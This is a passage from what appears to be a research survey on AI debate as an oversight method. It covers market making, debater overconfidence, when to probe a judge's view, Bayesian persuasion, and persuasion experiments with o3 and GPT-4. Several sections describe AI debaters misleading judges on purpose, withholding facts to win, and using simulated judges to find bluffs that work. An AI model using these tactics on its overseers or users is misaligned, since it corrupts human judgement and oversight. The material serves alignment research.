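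The main drawback is cost. The full tree takes about 52,500 calls to the debating model, or roughly $500 per question, and another turn with 20 samples would multiply this by about 20. The debaters' hidden reasoning was turned off to save money, so critics often raised several false objections before finding a real one, by which time the judge had reason to distrust them. The main experiments also used a judge that answers in a single word, because a judge that reasons first has to vote repeatedly, and many solutions then tie at the top. As n grows, the result depends on fewer samples and becomes noisier. The tree also contains only arguments that the model already produces occasionally, so it may miss ones that an opponent learns in training.

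*Strategic Planning and Rationalizing on Trees Make LLMs Better Debaters* (2025) describes a tree that takes less computation to build. The debater builds it before the debate to rehearse attacks on its main claims and defenses against them. Scoring models rate how strongly one argument supports or attacks another, and each claim's strength combines its own ratings with those of the replies a few steps below it. This avoids judging whole debates, but it measures how well a claim holds up against other arguments, which may not be what sways a particular judge.

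### Learning from the reward alone

Most debate training includes no explicit forecast of the verdict. Whatever the model learns about the judge becomes part of its debating habits. Using these habits takes no extra computation during a debate, but they provide no probability that anyone could check, and they are fitted to the judge and opponents the model trained with.

Some of what a debater learns about the judge carries over well to new questions. Kenton and colleagues repeated their training on a fifth of the problems. The gap between the reward on the training problems and the reward on new ones was large when rewards came from an answer key, and much smaller when they came from the judge. The researchers suggest that a judge's mistakes are similar from one question to the next, while mathematical skill is more specific to the question.

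Learning what will persuade the judge of the truth is harder. Kenton and colleagues also trained a critic on fixed solutions using the correct answers. The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well when rewarded for doing so correctly, but it improved slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. Since it could learn which solutions were right, it may not have learned what would change the judge's verdict. Kenton and colleagues offer two other possible explanations, that the judge's votes were too noisy to learn from or that the judge was too hard to persuade.

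### Market making

Hubinger proposed making the forecast itself the product of training. In *AI safety via market making* (2020), one model predicts what a human judge will finally think about a question, and a second model, the adversary, looks for arguments that will change the prediction. For a yes-or-no question, training repeats these steps:

1. The predictor states the probability that the judge will end up answering yes, given the arguments so far.
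2. The adversary, which can query the predictor, adds the argument that it expects to move this probability furthest, in either direction.
3. When the probability stops changing, or after a set number of rounds, the judge reads all the arguments and gives a final answer.
4. The predictor's loss depends on how far each of its predictions was from that answer. The adversary's reward for each argument is the size of the change it caused.

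After training, the developer discards the adversary and uses the predictor to answer questions.

The name comes from a comparison with a prediction market in which a trader can influence the event. Suppose a share that pays $1 if the event happens costs $0.60. A trader who can raise the true probability to 0.80 can profit by first buying "yes" shares, making an average of 33 cents per dollar spent. A trader who can lower it to 0.40 can first buy "no" shares at $0.40 and make an average of 50 cents per dollar. A stable price therefore suggests that nobody can profitably move the probability. Similarly, a stable prediction should already include the effect of every argument the adversary could make. This is a more ambitious target than V, which covers only what two particular debaters will say next.

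The adversary must care only about its current argument, which Hubinger calls per-step myopia. If it planned ahead, it could hand out its information in small pieces or mislead on purpose. For example, an honest argument that moves the prediction from 0.50 to 0.80 earns 0.30. If the adversary first makes a false argument that lowers the prediction to 0.20, it earns 0.30, and the honest argument that then raises it to 0.80 earns another 0.60, for a total of 0.90. Hubinger sees the requirement as an advantage because it may be easier to check whether a model plans ahead at all than how far ahead it plans.

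A comment on the proposal objects that market making can be much less efficient than debate. Suppose the judge must find the sum of a million numbers but can add only two at a time. In a debate, an opponent can point to the half where the total is wrong, then to the wrong half of that half, and after about 20 steps reach a claim the judge can check. In market making, the judge has to reach the answer from the arguments alone, which takes about a million steps. Hubinger replied that the adversary could cite the predictor's own answers for each half. But the judge would then have to trust answers it can't check, and outside arithmetic it is often unclear which questions are simpler than the original. The prediction may also never settle, if for every answer some argument would lead the judge away from it.

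There is little experimental evidence. Holmes, in *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making*, showed in a 2024 course project that open-weight language models can play both roles, but did not implement the reinforcement learning. *From Competition to Coordination* (2025) presents market making as a way to coordinate several language models and as a possible alternative to debate. (Prover-estimator debate, a later variant of debate, also has one player assign probabilities.)

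### Debaters expect to win too often

Researchers can also ask a debater how likely it is to win. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) reports 60 debates on policy questions among ten language models. After each of its three speeches, a model privately bet between 0 and 100 on its own victory. In further experiments, each model debated a copy of itself.

| Condition | Average bet after first speech | Average bet after last speech |
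|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9 | 83.3 |
| Two copies of one model, told they are equally capable | 64.1 | 75.2 |
| Two copies, also told that the chance is exactly 50% | 50.0 | 57.1 |
| Prompt to consider how the opponent could win | 67.0 | 70.1 |

One side wins each debate, so the two sides' bets should average 50, however unequal the models are. The bets also shouldn't trend upward, since a correct forecast doesn't drift. But the models' bets started too high and rose during the debate. Even models told that their chance was exactly 50% had raised their estimates by the end. Asking the models to consider how they might lose removed most of the rise but didn't fix the high starting point. College debaters in an earlier study were also overconfident, estimating their chances at 65% on average, but their estimates varied much more than the models' did.

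In 61.7% of the debates between different models, both sides put their chances of winning at 75% or more. Each debater had seen its own latest speech but not the opponent's, so two calibrated debaters could occasionally both be optimistic, though not this optimistic on average. Prasad and Nguyen therefore overstate slightly when they call the result logically impossible. A bigger limitation is that the AI judges often disagreed with one another, and even with themselves on the same debate, so the experiment can't establish whether higher bets went with better chances of winning. The models also had no training in debate and no feedback on their bets.

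Later studies found the same bias on tasks without an opponent. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) asked models from three families to estimate their chances on 1,140 programming tasks before trying them, and every model was overconfident. In *Blind Spots* (2026), which tested newer models on command-line tasks, average predicted success exceeded actual success by 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2, the best calibrated model, and by 38 points for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. On a harder set of tasks, the models lowered their predictions, but by less than their success fell.

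A debate forecast can also be wrong because it depends on what someone else will do. *Beyond Successful Play* (2026) tested how well language models predict an opponent's moves in a hide-and-seek game. Given the opponent's rules, GPT-5.4 could calculate the probabilities of the opponent's moves to within 0.001. Working out the opponent's situation from the play so far was harder. In a small test of 54 decisions, replacing the model's estimate of the relevant belief with the correct one from a simulator reduced the mean squared error of its forecasts from 0.043 to 0.015. A debater likewise has to infer what its opponent knows and what the judge believes.

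How much overconfidence matters depends on the decision. A debater that overestimates every option by 20 percentage points will still choose the better of two speeches, because that choice depends only on ranking them correctly. Ranking is a separate skill from avoiding overconfidence. In the 2025 programming study, the Claude models became less overconfident as they became more capable, yet most of them were worse than several Llama and GPT models at giving higher probabilities to the tasks they went on to solve. Overconfidence does distort decisions that depend on the probability itself. A debater that puts its chances at 80% when they are really 60% has less reason to concede a weak point, resign, or use a turn to find out what the judge thinks.

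## When it pays to check the judge's view early

A debater can probe the judge's view before the verdict by asking a question, reading a probability that the judge reports, or querying a model of the judge. A probe may use up a turn, help the opponent or change the judge's mind, so it is worth doing only if some possible answer would change what the debater does next.

### The value of a probe

Let W(a | s) be the debater's chance of winning with argument a after hearing answer s. The value of the probe is

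Σ_s P(s) max_a W(a | s) − max_a W(a)

In the first term, the debater hears the answer and then picks the best argument for it. In the second, it picks one argument without asking. If the same argument is best after every answer, the terms are equal and the probe is worth nothing, however much the debater has learned about the judge. (An "argument" here can also be a concession or a resignation.)

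In an example with invented numbers, type S judges respond best to short arguments and type L judges to long, detailed ones. The debater thinks the judge is type S with probability 0.6 and type L with probability 0.4.

| Argument | Wins against S | Wins against L | Wins if the type is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| E (short) | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.60 |
| F (detailed) | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.52 |

Without a probe, the debater uses E and wins with probability 0.60. Now suppose a probe names the judge's type correctly with probability q, whichever type it is. A debater that uses E after the answer "S" and F after the answer "L" wins with probability

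0.6 [0.8q + 0.4(1 − q)] + 0.4 [0.7q + 0.3(1 − q)] = 0.36 + 0.40q

| Accuracy q | Probability of S after the answer "L" | Best argument after "L" | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.55 | E | 0.60 |
| 0.75 | 0.33 | F | 0.66 |
| 0.80 | 0.27 | F | 0.68 |
| 1.00 | 0 | F | 0.76 |

E and F are equally good when the two types are equally likely, so the debater should switch to F only if the answer "L" lowers the probability of S from 0.6 to below 0.5. This happens only if q is above 0.6. At q = 0.55, the answer carries some information, but E is still the better choice. A debater that trusted a useless probe (q = 0.5) and switched arguments when the answer was "L" would win only 56% of the time, less often than if it had never asked.

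If the probe takes up a turn that would otherwise have added 0.08 to the chance of winning, it has to raise that chance from 0.60 to more than 0.68. This requires an accuracy above 0.8.

Overconfidence about the judge's type affects this calculation, but overestimating every win rate equally doesn't. A debater that is 90% sure of facing type S expects to win 75% of the time without a probe and 79% with a perfect one. It would refuse to give up the turn for that 4-point gain, although a perfect probe adds 16 points at the true odds.

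### Early or late

As the vacation example showed, the judge's view early in a debate can be a poor guide to the verdict. Checking later gives the debater a better prediction but less time to use it.

To include both effects in the example, suppose that accuracy rises during the debate and that the gain is proportional to the share of the debate that remains.

| Time of the probe | Accuracy | Gain if the whole debate remained | Share remaining | Actual gain |
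|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first speech | 0.70 | 0.04 | 1 | 0.04 |
| After one third | 0.85 | 0.10 | 2/3 | 0.067 |
| After two thirds | 0.95 | 0.14 | 1/3 | 0.047 |

The middle probe is best. It is the only one worth making if the penalty for a probe is 0.05, and none is worth making if the penalty is 0.08. But the proportional rule is only a convenient assumption. If the last rebuttal decides most debates, far more than a third of the gain may still be available after two thirds of the time has passed.

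The best time to check also depends on what the debater wants to know. A judge's taste for short arguments probably won't change during the debate, so the debater should ask about it at once. If accuracy were 0.85 throughout, for example, the three gains would be 0.10, 0.067 and 0.033. Waiting makes more sense for a judge's current leaning, which does change.

### Querying a simulated judge

Economists have studied a version of this problem with no opponent. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) describe a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor chooses what kind of investigation to run, but must report the result honestly. The judge knows how the investigation works and initially thinks there is a 30% chance the defendant is guilty. After seeing the result, the judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence.

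The judge acquits everyone if there is no investigation, and convicts only the 30% of defendants who are guilty if the investigation is perfect. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that returns "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for three sevenths of the innocent ones. It then returns "guilty" 60% of the time, and half of those defendants are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict.

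The judge therefore convicts 60% of defendants, despite knowing that only 30% are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions. All the acquittals and half the convictions are correct, so the judge is right 70% of the time. Acquitting everyone would have given the same accuracy, so the evidence has greatly helped the prosecutor without helping the judge.

The best investigation depends on how much evidence the judge demands, so it is useful for the prosecutor to find this out first. Suppose lenient judges convict when they think guilt is at least 50% likely, and strict judges when they think it is at least 75% likely. With the weak investigation just described, the prosecutor wins 60% of cases before a lenient judge and none before a strict one. A stronger investigation returns "guilty" for only one seventh of the innocent. With it, the prosecutor wins 40%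 of cases before either judge, and the judge is right 90% of the time. In the next table, a query tells the prosecutor which judge is presiding.

| Lenient judges | Query | Best plan for the prosecutor | Convictions | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | No | Strong investigation for all | 40% | 90% |
| 50% | Yes | Weak for lenient, strong for strict | 50% | 80% |
| 90% | No | Weak investigation for all | 54% | 70% |
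| 90% | Yes | Weak for lenient, strong for strict | 58% | 72% |

The query helps the prosecutor in both cases. When half the judges are lenient, it makes verdicts less accurate because lenient judges now get weaker evidence. When 90% are lenient, it makes them slightly more accurate because strict judges now get stronger evidence.

Harris, Immorlica and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Persuasion Through Simulation*, show how to choose such queries when there are many types of receiver. Their game works as follows:

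1. The sender queries a simulation of the receiver up to K times. Each query specifies a messaging policy and a message, and the simulation returns the action that the receiver would take.
2. The sender commits to a messaging policy, a rule for choosing messages in each state of the world. The receiver sees this policy.
3. The sender learns the true state and sends a message according to the policy.
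4. The receiver updates their belief and acts.

The receiver has only two actions, and the sender always prefers the same one. Both know the prior probabilities of the states and of the receiver's types. The types can be ranked from most to least skeptical, so that any message that persuades one type also persuades every less skeptical type.

Because of this ordering, each answer cuts the line of types at one point. K queries can distinguish at most 2^K ranges, separated by 2^K − 1 cut points, so three queries can place the receiver in one of eight ranges. The algorithm finds the set of cut points that gives the sender the highest payoff, then uses binary search over them to choose each query. It comes within any chosen error ε of the best possible payoff in polynomial time, but the bound on its running time grows as 1/ε⁷, so halving the error can multiply the running time by 128.

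Choosing each query for its immediate benefit can be a mistake. With four judge types and two queries, the first query should always separate the two most skeptical types from the other two, even if another split would help more right away, because only an even split lets the second query identify the type exactly. So a debater should also count a query as useful if its answer changes the next query.

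Harris and colleagues extend the method to queries with different prices. Binary search may no longer be best, since the middle query could be the most expensive. The sender might instead start with a cheaper query that splits the possibilities less evenly, then pay for the expensive one only if still needed, or stop early.

They also allow the simulation to be wrong. If the simulated type is usually close to the true one, and the sender treats the receiver as slightly more skeptical than the simulation suggests, the sender's loss grows smoothly with the error. In the prosecutor's case, suppose the simulation puts the judge's threshold at 50%, but it could be as high as 55%. A prosecutor who designs the investigation for a 50% threshold might win no cases. Designing it for 55% lets the prosecutor win 54.5% of cases, slightly fewer than the 60% possible if the prosecutor were certain that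 the threshold was 50%.

If the queries can divide the types in arbitrary ways, finding the best queries is NP-complete, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve every case unless P = NP. The proof uses set cover, the problem of choosing a few sets that together contain every item. Here the items are types, and each set contains the types that one query can identify. With three or more actions, one query can separate several types at once, and the natural extension of the algorithm no longer runs in polynomial time.

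These limits matter for debate because judges usually differ in more than how skeptical they are. The S and L judges already don't fit the ordering, since E works better on one and F on the other. This is harmless with two types, but a judge's patience, mathematical skill and trust in quotations could combine into many types with no natural order.

Another difference is that in Harris and colleagues' game, the sender commits to a policy that the receiver can see, so the receiver has no reason to care what the sender asked the simulation. A debate judge sees only the speech. A sensible judge would be less impressed by a speech if they knew the debater had tested a hundred on a simulated judge and kept the most convincing one, but the judge has no way to know this.

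A simulated judge also has to resemble the real one. One receiver prompt in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) tells a language model to update by Bayes' rule and always choose the best action, which is a high standard for a human judge. But some of what a persuader learns does transfer between models. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train small models to persuade a fixed model receiver, and they also became more persuasive to receivers built on other models. The experiments had no opponent who could point out what the persuader left out.

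### Asking the judge directly

A real judge may have a reason to answer strategically. Suppose the prosecutor asks the judge how much evidence a conviction requires. A lenient judge who answers truthfully gets the weak investigation and is right 70% of the time, but one who claims to be strict gets the strong investigation and is right 90% of the time. The prosecutor should therefore expect every judge to claim to be strict, and learns nothing from the answer. With equal numbers of lenient and strict judges, asking the judge leaves the conviction rate at 40%, whereas querying an accurate simulation raised it to 50%.

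Kolotilin, Mylovanov and colleagues (2017), in *Persuasion of a Privately Informed Receiver*, prove a general version of this result. They compare a sender who asks the receiver's type and adapts the information to the reply with one who gives every receiver the same information. Asking adds nothing under three conditions:

- The receiver chooses between two actions.
- The receiver's type is independent of the state of the world.
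- Both players' payoffs are linear in the state.

Because the receiver can misreport, the adaptive scheme amounts to a menu from which each type picks the information it likes best. Kolotilin and colleagues show that a single scheme for everyone can give the sender and every type of receiver the same expected payoffs they would get from the menu. With only two possible states, such as guilt and innocence, asking never helps, even if payoffs aren't linear.

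With three or more actions, asking receivers their type can help because different types may want different details. In one of the paper's examples, the sender wants the receiver to take the highest of three actions, and one type of receiver cares a lot about a distinction between the two lower ones. The sender reveals that distinction only to receivers who report being this type, but gives them vaguer information about when the highest action is justified. Receivers of this type still report honestly because they want to know the distinction, and they take the highest action more often.

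A judge who must pick one of two debaters fits the two-action case. A judge who gives a probability or a score has more than two actions, so asking for the judge's view early might be useful even if the judge answers strategically. Asking might also be useful with a two-way verdict if the judge answers honestly. A model judge that gains nothing from better evidence has no obvious reason to misreport its view, but a person who wants to reach the right answer might well exaggerate their doubts.

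### When stating a view changes it

A judge's early answer, even an honest one, can affect the verdict if the judge then sticks to it. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between two possible latitudes for a city. They then gave each model advice, supposedly from a second model with a stated accuracy, and let it answer again. Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 32.5% of the time when the researchers hid its first answer and 13.1% when they left it visible. With the first answer visible and no advice either way, it never changed its answer.

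Suppose a debate judge changes their mind at these rates, equally often in either direction. The experiment did not test this assumption. If there is a 70% chance that the judge currently favors a debater, that debater wins 57% of the time when the judge keeps quiet and 65% when the judge first states a view. If the chance is only 40%, the win rates are 47% and 43%. A debater who expects to be ahead can therefore gain from having the judge state a view early, even without learning anything from it. This may reduce accuracy, because it makes the judge less responsive to later arguments that would have corrected a mistake.

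The effect may be weaker in current models. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) presented models with opinions on moral questions and varied the supposed source. Models adopted an opinion far more often when told it was their own past judgment, but this effect was large in older models and much smaller in newer ones. Kumaran and colleagues also found that models gave opposing advice more weight than Bayes' rule prescribes, so a judge that has stated a view can still change it.

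Simulated juries provide weaker evidence. In *12 Angry AI Agents* (2026), 17 of 18 juries of language models failed to reach a verdict. The one that succeeded had skipped the initial vote, but two other juries of the same model also skipped it and failed.

Asking the judge about a side issue instead of the verdict doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) inserted a yes-or-no answer into a model's earlier turn and found that this shifted how the model answered a different question.

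Asking a judge the same question twice can also change its answer. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) studied panels of model judges that became much more unanimous after a round of debate. Having the judges reconsider the question without seeing any other judge's opinion accounted for 79.6% of the increase. A debater that checks the judge's view before and after a speech may therefore overestimate the speech's effect, unless it knows how much the judge's answer changes without a speech in between.

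With a model judge, though not a human one, the debater or trainer can avoid these effects by questioning a copy of the judge and then discarding it. Liu, Shen and colleagues did this with their simulated listener. Kumaran and colleagues similarly measured a model's confidence without leaving it any memory of the measurement.

### Who hears the answer

The calculations so far leave out how the opponent reacts. Suppose that, while the debater chooses between E and F, the opponent prepares a reply for one type of judge. If the reply suits the actual judge, it lowers the debater's chance of winning by 0.20. Otherwise it has no effect.

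| Who knows the judge's type | Debater wins | Opponent wins |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Debater only | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| Both | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Opponent only | 0.40 | 0.60 |

A private answer raises the debater's chances by 0.16 and a public one by 0.08. Each row adds up to 1, so no answer can help both sides. A public answer can also hurt the debater who asks for it. If a suitable reply took off 0.50 instead of 0.20 (without going below zero), a public answer would lower the debater's chances from 0.30 to 0.26.

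A private answer can't hurt the debater who receives it if both debaters play their best. *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games and a Partial Converse* (Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel, 2020) proves that more information can't hurt the player who receives it in a broad class of zero-sum games. *Evaluating Information in Zero-Sum Games with Incomplete Information on Both Sides* reaches the same conclusion in a somewhat different setting. Both results also apply to constant-sum games such as this one, because subtracting a constant from the payoffs doesn't change how anyone should play.

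Extra private information can't lower the value of a zero-sum game for a player, because that value is what the player can guarantee against any opponent. A debater can ignore the private answer and use its old strategy, which keeps the old guarantee whatever the opponent suspects. *Zero-Sum Games involving Teams against Teams* (2022) warns that being able to ignore information doesn't directly prove it harmless in games, because the opponent may play differently against someone who is better informed.

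Gossner and Mertens (2020), in *The Value of Information in Zero-Sum Games*, prove that two ways of informing the players have the same value in every zero-sum game only if they are equivalent in a precise sense. A probe that leaves the players with information not equivalent to what they had before therefore changes the value of some zero-sum game, but perhaps not the one being played. At an accuracy of 0.55, for example, the probe of the judge's type was worthless because both answers led to E.

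The value of a probe may also depend on what the opponent knows, although in the table, learning the judge's type is worth 0.16 to the debater whether or not the opponent knows the type. Gensbittel, Pęski and Renault (2021), in *Value-Based Distance Between Information Structures*, describe conditions under which one player's information loses value when the other learns something, and conditions under which it gains value.

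In a debate, the opponent may be able to infer even a private answer from the debater's speech. If the debater uses E only for type S and F only for type L, an opponent who hears the speech before choosing a reply learns the judge's type, and the debater wins 0.56 of the time, the same as if the answer had been public. To keep the 0.64 win rate, the debater has to use the answer in a speech that the opponent cannot reply to, such as a final rebuttal, which is another reason to probe late.

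All this assumes that one side's gain is the other's loss. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel give an example, due to Bassan and colleagues, where that isn't true. Two players guess the color of a card in turn, and the second hears the first guess. If both guess the same color, each gets $2. If they differ, the one who is right gets $6 and the other gets nothing. When neither knows the color, the second player should always disagree with the first, and each expects $3. When both know it, both name the correct color and get $2, so the public information leaves each of them a dollar worse off.

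In some debate formats, the two sides' rewards also don't add up to a constant. In the format of Elasky and colleagues, the critic can agree with the proposer and both can win, so a public answer could help both. The sum also varies if each side's reward is the logarithm of the judge's confidence, and the guarantee for private probes then no longer applies.

### Effects on the judge's accuracy

Whether a probe makes the judge more accurate depends on which arguments it leads the debater to use. We return to the first example, without the opponent's prepared replies, and assume that the debater is right in half of the debates. Without a probe, the debater uses E and wins 60% of the time, whether right or wrong. The judge is therefore correct in 60% of the debates where the debater is right and 40% of those where the debater is wrong, or 50% overall. The table shows the effect of a perfect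 probe.

| Who can use F | Wins when right | Wins when wrong | Overall win rate | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any debater | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| Only a debater with the right answer | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Only a debater with the wrong answer | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.42 |

In the second row, F might be a detailed proof that exists only for correct answers. An honest debater learns from the probe that this judge is willing to read it. In the third row, F might be an elaborate bluff that is pointless when the debater can argue for the truth, and a dishonest debater learns from the probe which judges will fall for it. The overall win rate is 0.68 in both rows, so training that rewards only winning would encourage the probe equally, even though it makes the judge more accurate in the second row and less accurate in the third.

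## What debaters do when the judge's view is hidden or visible

Experiments suggest that a language model can have the skill of using a judge's view without the skill of finding out what that view is. Some of the experiments tested debate, but others tested one-sided persuasion, where nobody argues back, so their results apply only partly to debate.

### A target that responds only to facts

The most direct comparison comes from *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026). Theory of mind is the ability to reason about what others believe and want. The study used a game of one-sided persuasion, in which a persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals. In a scenario about AI policy, for example, each proposal may raise or lower safety, development speed and public trust, which makes nine effects in total. The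 persuader knows all nine, and the target knows five.

The researchers chose the proposals' effects so that the persuader can't win by staying silent or by disclosing everything. Suppose the persuader wants proposal A, while the target prefers C at first and would prefer B if it knew everything. The target likes both speed and safety, so the persuader can win by disclosing two particular facts, for example that A speeds up development and that C makes models less safe. If it also mentions that B would increase both speed and public trust, the target switches to B and the persuader loses.

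In the first experiment, the target was a program that accepted every disclosed fact as true and always picked the proposal that best fit its assigned values. Rhetoric had no effect on it. It answered questions about its knowledge and values but volunteered nothing. The persuader could see this information on the screen in one condition and had to ask for it in the other.

OpenAI's o3 won 65% of its games when it could see the target's views and 6% when it couldn't. People won 22% when they could see the views and 29% when they couldn't. Each figure comes from about 200 games.

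To see how bad 6% is, consider a persuader that discloses n facts at random, possibly repeating itself. Two of the nine facts help, two do harm and five make no difference. The chance of winning is

(7/9)^n [1 − 2(6/7)^n + (5/7)^n]

The first factor is the chance of avoiding both harmful facts, and the bracket is the chance that both helpful facts come up when every disclosure is drawn from the other seven. The product is highest at six disclosures, where it reaches 7.5%. So o3 did no better with hidden views than a persuader that chose its disclosures at random.

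With hidden views, o3 asked an average of 4.7 questions per game, compared with 6.1 for people, so a lack of questions doesn't explain its low win rate. They differed more in how many facts they disclosed. People disclosed 2.5 per game and o3 disclosed 5.3, though only two facts could help. By the formula, disclosing five facts at random wins 7.4% of games, which is about o3's win rate. Disclosing two or three at random wins only 2% to 5%, so people, who won 29%, must often have chosen facts to suit the target.

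*Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study with the same game, shows how the order of questions and disclosures matters. It tested o1-preview, a predecessor of o3, which won 78% of games when views were visible. When views were hidden, its success rate was 11 percentage points lower than people's. In its first message it disclosed 2.3 facts on average, while people disclosed 0.5 and mostly asked questions. A harmful fact can't be taken back, so an answer is no use if it arrives after the disclosure. People's success rate rose from zero after one message to 20% after three and 29% after eight. The models did no better with eight messages than with one.

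The 2025 study also separates collecting information from using it. GPT-4o and the Llama 3.1 models won no more than 20% of games even with visible views, so they couldn't have made much use of the answers. o1-preview could use the information but rarely collected all of it. When Moore and colleagues put an example of a well-played game in its prompt, it won 60% of games with hidden views. When they made it choose on each turn between asking and disclosing, it won 80%, about as many as when it could see everything. A hint that it might want to ask about the target's preferences made little difference. Each variant had only 20 games, but the improvements are too large to attribute to chance. The weaker models also asked more questions in these variants but won no more often.

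Moore and colleagues suggest that o3 works from associations between situations and successful arguments, while people have a causal model of how beliefs and desires produce choices. They acknowledge that the results could also be explained by poor planning, limited working memory, a mismatch with such an uncooperative target, or errors by the model that classified messages as questions or disclosures. The 80% figure makes a planning failure look likely, at least for o1-preview. It could use the answers but did not habitually get them first, which is probably easier to correct through training than an inability to use them.

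People won no more often when they could see the target's views (the small drop was not statistically significant), whereas o3's win rate rose by 59 percentage points. People still asked 3.4 questions per game, although the answers were on the screen. The information was useful, because a persuader that can see the target's views can win with a single message. But a player has to keep track of up to 17 pieces of information, and the researchers suspect that many people never fully understood the instructions. The difference in win rate between the hidden and visible conditions therefore reflects how well a persuader can use the information.

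These experiments used the April 2025 version of o3, and nobody seems to have published a rerun of the game with a newer model. (*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) studies the related question of how well language models can induce beliefs through planning and action.) The 6% is therefore weak evidence about current models, especially since changing the reply format fixed most of the problem in an even older model.

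### People as targets

In their second and third experiments, Moore and colleagues replaced the program with people. In the second, each target played a role with assigned values and earned a bonus for choosing the best proposal by those values. In the third, targets followed their own preferences, which the researchers had estimated from a survey. "Visible" in that experiment meant that the persuader could see some of the target's survey answers. The last two columns of the table give averages per game with hidden views.

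| Target | Persuader | Wins, views visible | Wins, views hidden | Questions | Facts disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | o3 | 65% | 6% | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| Program | People | 22% | 29% | 6.1 | 2.5 |
| Person with assigned values | o3 | 66% | 51% | 0.4 | 4.4 |
| Person with assigned values | People | 35% | 34% | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| Person with own values | o3 | 94% | 43% | 0.6 | 5.1 |
| Person with own values | People | 54% | 37% | 1.3 | 2.6 |

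o3 almost stopped asking questions and did far better. It beat the human persuaders in all four comparisons, although its lead with hidden views was not statistically significant in either experiment.

To find out why, the researchers worked out what the program would have chosen after each conversation with a human target. With hidden views and assigned values, the facts o3 disclosed would have persuaded the program in 2% of games, while o3 actually persuaded 51% of people. The figures for human persuaders were 2% and 34%. So nearly all of this success came from something the program didn't respond to.

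Part of it was goodwill. When two proposals looked equally good, the program stuck with its first preference, while a person could let the persuader have their way without losing anything. People also revealed what they cared about, for instance by asking which option would be best for the environment. They didn't seem to be making careless mistakes, since by their assigned values their choices were almost never worse than the program's and were better in 19% of games. In the third experiment, persuaders could also change what the target cared about. In one conversation, o3 argued that tight safety controls often hide problems.

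Asking questions matters most when the judge responds only to relevant facts and doesn't reveal its views unprompted. The persuader doesn't need to ask if the judge volunteers its concerns, and may not need to know them if general-purpose arguments work.

However, the third experiment suggests that o3 could still have won more games by asking more questions. It won 94% of games when it had the survey answers and 43% when it didn't, yet asked only 0.6 questions per game in the second case. If a question or two could have drawn out the same information, o3 gave up about half of its possible wins by not asking. But those percentages come from 18 and 23 games, and the difference is no longer statistically significant if the excluded games are counted. The researchers excluded more than half of all games in this experiment, mostly because the target's first choice didn't match the values estimated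 from the survey. In the second experiment, the gap between 66% and 51% could be due to chance.

None of these persuaders faced an opponent, which matters more than usual here because the game rewards leaving facts out. An opponent who listed all nine facts would beat every persuader in front of the program, which would then choose B. Knowing which facts the judge lacks is very valuable to a persuader who can keep the rest hidden, but a well-informed opponent would mostly remove that advantage by revealing them. A probe could still help a debater in other ways, such as by showing which step of a proof the judge doesn't follow, but the game doesn't measure these. The 59-point gap is therefore a poor estimate of how much a probe would help a debater.

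### Trying out arguments on a simulated judge

In Khan and colleagues' debate experiments, best-of-N sampling let debaters check an argument before making it. A scoring model chose among up to 32 versions of a speech and, like the judge, couldn't see the story. In the main experiments, the scoring model and the judge were both GPT-4-Turbo, so the method amounts to querying a simulated judge in private, which takes extra compute but no speaking time.

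Choosing among several drafts made debaters more persuasive. Choosing among four raised Claude 2.1's rating by 79 points on the Elo scale, a system from chess that turns win rates into ratings. A 79-point lead corresponds to winning about 61% of debates against the same model without this method. For GPT-4-Turbo, the benefit leveled off after 16 drafts. Having another model criticize a draft and then revising it helped less, which suggests that the models were better at recognizing a persuasive argument than at saying how to improve one.

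Judges were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. With debaters that chose among 16 versions, the GPT-4-Turbo judge was right 76% of the time, compared with 48% when it saw only the question and the answers. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60%. Debaters did better when they argued for the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for more persuasive debaters.

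In consultancy, by contrast, the same method helped consultants arguing for the wrong answer more than those arguing for the right one, and judge accuracy fell as the number of versions grew. With 16 versions, the model judge was right only 54% of the time and human judges 78%.

This may be because the scoring model's ratings of individual speeches varied more from one version to the next for the wrong side than for the right side. A debater with a weak case has many bad arguments and a few that might work, so it has a lot to gain from finding out which is which. A debater with a strong case has less to gain because most of its arguments are fairly good. On this measure alone, access to a simulated judge helps the liar more, as it did in consultancy. But in debate, the honest side can use the same method to find better quotations and replies, and in these experiments that was enough to reverse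 the effect. These results come from debates with quotations that the judge could trust. When the researchers took quotations away, arguing for the wrong answer became easier and accuracy dropped.

The match between the simulated judge and the real one also mattered. When Khan and colleagues chose speeches with GPT-4-Base, a version of the model that hadn't been trained as an assistant, the GPT-4-Turbo judge was less accurate. Matching a human judge is harder still. The researchers tested two weaker debaters on people, Claude 2.1 with four versions of each speech and GPT-3.5 with 16. Model judges had rated the two 139 points apart, but people judged their debates with very similar accuracy. The researchers conclude that different things persuade people and models.

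### Judges who reveal their doubts

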